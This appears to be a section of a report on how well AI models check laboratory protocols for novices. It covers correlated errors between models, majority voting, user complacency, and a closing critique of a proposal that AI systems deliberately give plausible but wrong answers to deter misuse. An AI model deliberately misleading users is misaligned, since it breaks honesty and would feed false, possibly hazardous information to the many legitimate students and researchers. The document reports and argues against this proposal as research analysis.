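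*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) presents a system that looks for four kinds of defect before a person or robot carries out a protocol: a wrong quantity or material, a missing step, an inconsistency between distant steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. The system proposes a small repair, then compares the new version with the original to check that the repair hasn't changed anything that was right. If it has, the system tries again, up to 12 times. The paper reports that the system corrected protocols better than leading general-purpose models did.

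When the protocol doesn't have enough information to resolve an ambiguity, the system leaves the question for a person. This is safer than guessing, but a novice may be unable to answer. For example, if a recipe calls for "some stock solution" without stating the target concentration, the novice has to know what concentration the experiment needs.

A text checker also has no access to what happened at the bench. It will approve a correct recipe even if the novice misreads the pipette or takes the wrong bottle. A photograph may show a mistake such as an empty tube, but not that a clear liquid came from a mislabelled container. The novice can report measurements, but only after doing some of the work.

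### How often AI checkers are right

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested several models as checkers of biological protocols. The models received the experiment's purpose and the full protocol, but no results. The researchers had introduced errors into sound protocols with a language model's help, so they knew which steps were wrong.

| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | Sound protocols judged faulty |
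|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM, trained for this task | 70.3% | 1.6% | 9.4% |

If 5 of 100 steps were wrong, at these rates GPT-6-luna would flag about 3 of the wrong steps and 8 of the right ones, so about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. BioPRM would flag between 3 and 4 wrong steps and between 1 and 2 right ones, so about 70% would be correct.

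With GPT-6-luna, the novice would therefore have 11 warnings to judge and 2 unflagged errors to find. This is easier than searching all 100 steps, but the novice would still have to detect errors. A novice who accepted every warning would risk replacing 8 correct steps with worse ones.

BioPRM's advantage may be smaller in real use because it was trained and tested on the same kind of constructed errors. Real errors may also be harder for any checker to find, particularly if the checker shares the misconception that caused them.

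Older open-weight models, which anyone can download, did poorly on a related test. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four of them found between 12.5% and 25% of the mistakes that would make a laboratory protocol fail. The models had to identify the mistake in their own words and ignore harmless changes, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

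If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss an error 9% of the time (30% × 30%). But if the second is certain to miss half of the errors that the first misses, that half alone makes up 15% of all errors. The second checker also misses 30% of the other half, which adds 4.5%. Together, the checkers then miss 19.5% of errors, more than twice as many as independent checkers would.

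The difference affects how many plans work. In the table, the AI gets 5% of steps wrong, the novice repairs every error that a checker finds, and there are no false alarms.

| Checking | Errors missed | 20-step plans that work |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 74% |
| Two independent checkers | 9% | 91% |
| Two checkers with shared blind spots | 19.5% | 82% |

A third independent checker would reduce the share of errors missed to 2.7%. If it and any further checkers had the same blind spots as the first two, the share would stay above 15%.

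Different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This may be partly because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but a novice would be misled either way.

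More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but be less useful for catching each other's.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. A novice who checks a strong model with a weaker one may therefore get many false alarms.

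Taking a majority vote among models does not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a novice would have had to know which model to believe.

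Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). This was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, so testing checkers in pairs can underestimate how often a large group will all fail on the same problem. On graduate-level science questions without answer choices, every model failed the same 12.7%.

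The pattern also appears in medicine. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or scans. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. The researchers had picked cases they expected the systems to fail, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. But the answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty, so a user could not have recognised the failures from their tone.

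### When a second model still helps

Comparing models can still be much better than relying on one. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem in a mathematics competition. Its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer that a panel of different models most often reached was right 56.7% of the time. When a single model scored the solutions instead, accuracy was 30.0%.

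Liu explains that models tend to make different mistakes in mathematics, so they agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Comparing answers worked less well in science, where four models all gave the same wrong answer to 3% of graduate-level questions. Laboratory guidance also depends on factual knowledge that models may share, so agreement between models is probably weaker evidence there than in competition mathematics.

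Novices can reduce the errors that models share by choosing models that differ more from each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the patterns in 38 models' writing and then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Diversity roughly halved the excess but did not remove it, and novices have no simple way to measure how much two models differ.

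Asking the same model again is a weaker check. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on two versions of the same mortgage problems. Models were 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when they got the other wrong as when they got it right.

Human advice may be more independent than a second chatbot's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were older, and forecasting is very different from laboratory work. Still, a person or a physical measurement may catch errors that two chatbots share. In the dye exercise, a novice could measure a ready-made solution of known strength alongside the new one. If the two readings differed, something would be wrong, even if no model had flagged an error in the recipe.

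### When AI answers conflict

Disagreement between models is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which answer is wrong, as participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of people using ChatGPT, found that contradictions could reduce trust. One participant rejected an answer because ChatGPT had been inconsistent on simple questions.

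Overall, however, participants in that study changed their answers between its two parts in only 3 of 47 instances. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The researchers did not intend the study to give statistically significant results, and it did not test advice from two separate models. It does suggest that researchers should record what people finally do about a contradiction, because people may lose some trust without changing their answer.

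A fair test would give novices two conflicting recipes for a dye solution, one right and one wrong, and vary how well each was explained. It should also include pairs in which both recipes are wrong. Otherwise, participants could succeed by picking the right recipe without showing that they could correct an error on their own.

### Whether people check less when errors are rare

Users may stop checking a model that is almost always right. Research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives good reason to expect this, since it found that people monitoring for a rare signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and as the task gets longer. But reading a protocol differs from watching for a signal because the reader can stop, calculate and look things up.

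The kind of error may matter as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. If better models stop making obvious mistakes first, the remaining errors will be harder to spot and less likely to make users suspicious.

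Vicente and Matute's experiment shows the effect of a warning. It does not test the effect of a falling error rate, because all of its students saw the same number of AI errors. None of the main uplift studies varied the error rate either.

A more accurate model can leave fewer errors in the final plan even if people check less. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% of steps. A novice who repaired half of the errors used to end up with 2.5% of steps wrong. If this novice stops checking completely, only 1% will be wrong.

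Smaller improvements could leave careful users with more errors. Suppose the error rate halves, from 5% to 2.5%, and a novice's repair rate also halves, from 80% to 40%. The share of the plan's steps that are still wrong then rises from 1% to 1.5%. Someone who never repaired errors can't be made worse off this way, so the people most at risk are those who used to check well.

An AI checker could have the same effect. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a mediocre AI can still improve safety if it notices hazards that people miss. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI independently catches 60%, both miss 8%. The paper acknowledges that complacency may reduce this gain. If the person relies on the AI and catches only 50%, both miss 20%, the same share the person missed alone.

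Researchers could test this by giving two groups of novices the same dye procedures, with errors in 20% of the steps for one group and 2% for the other. Both versions would contain the same few errors near the end. If the 2% group missed more of these shared errors, the likely cause would be that it had seen fewer errors earlier. The study would need many participants because each would see only a few of the shared errors.

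### Misleading answers as a deterrent

Novices' inability to detect errors has also led to a proposal to prevent misuse by giving plausible but wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues claim that such answers are often more effective than refusals. They reason that a refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt determined users to look elsewhere, while a misleading answer can raise their confidence and lead them to waste effort.

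Their trial provides little evidence for this, because they did not randomly assign anyone to receive refusals or deliberately wrong answers. Most participants in the AI arm reported no difficulty with safeguards, which suggests that refusals seldom stopped them but doesn't show that misleading answers would have.

The trial by Teng and colleagues makes part of the argument plausible. Misleading explanations reduced medical students' accuracy but raised their confidence as much as correct ones did. But the students had to answer from the explanations they were given, whereas someone with more time could consult another model, read a paper or learn from a failed experiment.

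A harmless trial could randomly assign novices to an AI that gives a correct dye recipe, one that refuses to give any recipe, or one that gives a plausible wrong recipe. Participants should be free to use other sources and have several days to try again. Researchers would measure how many eventually succeed, how long they take, and whether they notice a wrong recipe. A test that ended with the first attempt would exaggerate the effect of misleading answers, because participants who get a bad plate reading might go back and look for the mistake.

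The policy would also harm legitimate users. Suppose a filter identifies 1,000 people asking sensitive questions, and only one of them intends harm. Misleading all of them would give false information to 999 students, teachers and researchers. If they were refused, they would know they need another source, whereas a wrong answer may waste weeks of their work or create a safety hazard. Those with the least training would be least able to detect the error.

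Novices who knew that a model sometimes misleads people on purpose would have a reason to doubt any surprising instruction, even a correct one. This could increase false alarms in ordinary work.

Misleading answers would probably work least well against people with relevant training, who are more likely to recognise an implausible instruction or work out why an experiment failed. The commentary on the trial by Hong and colleagues argues that trained people pose the greater risk. If so, the policy would be least effective against the main threat.
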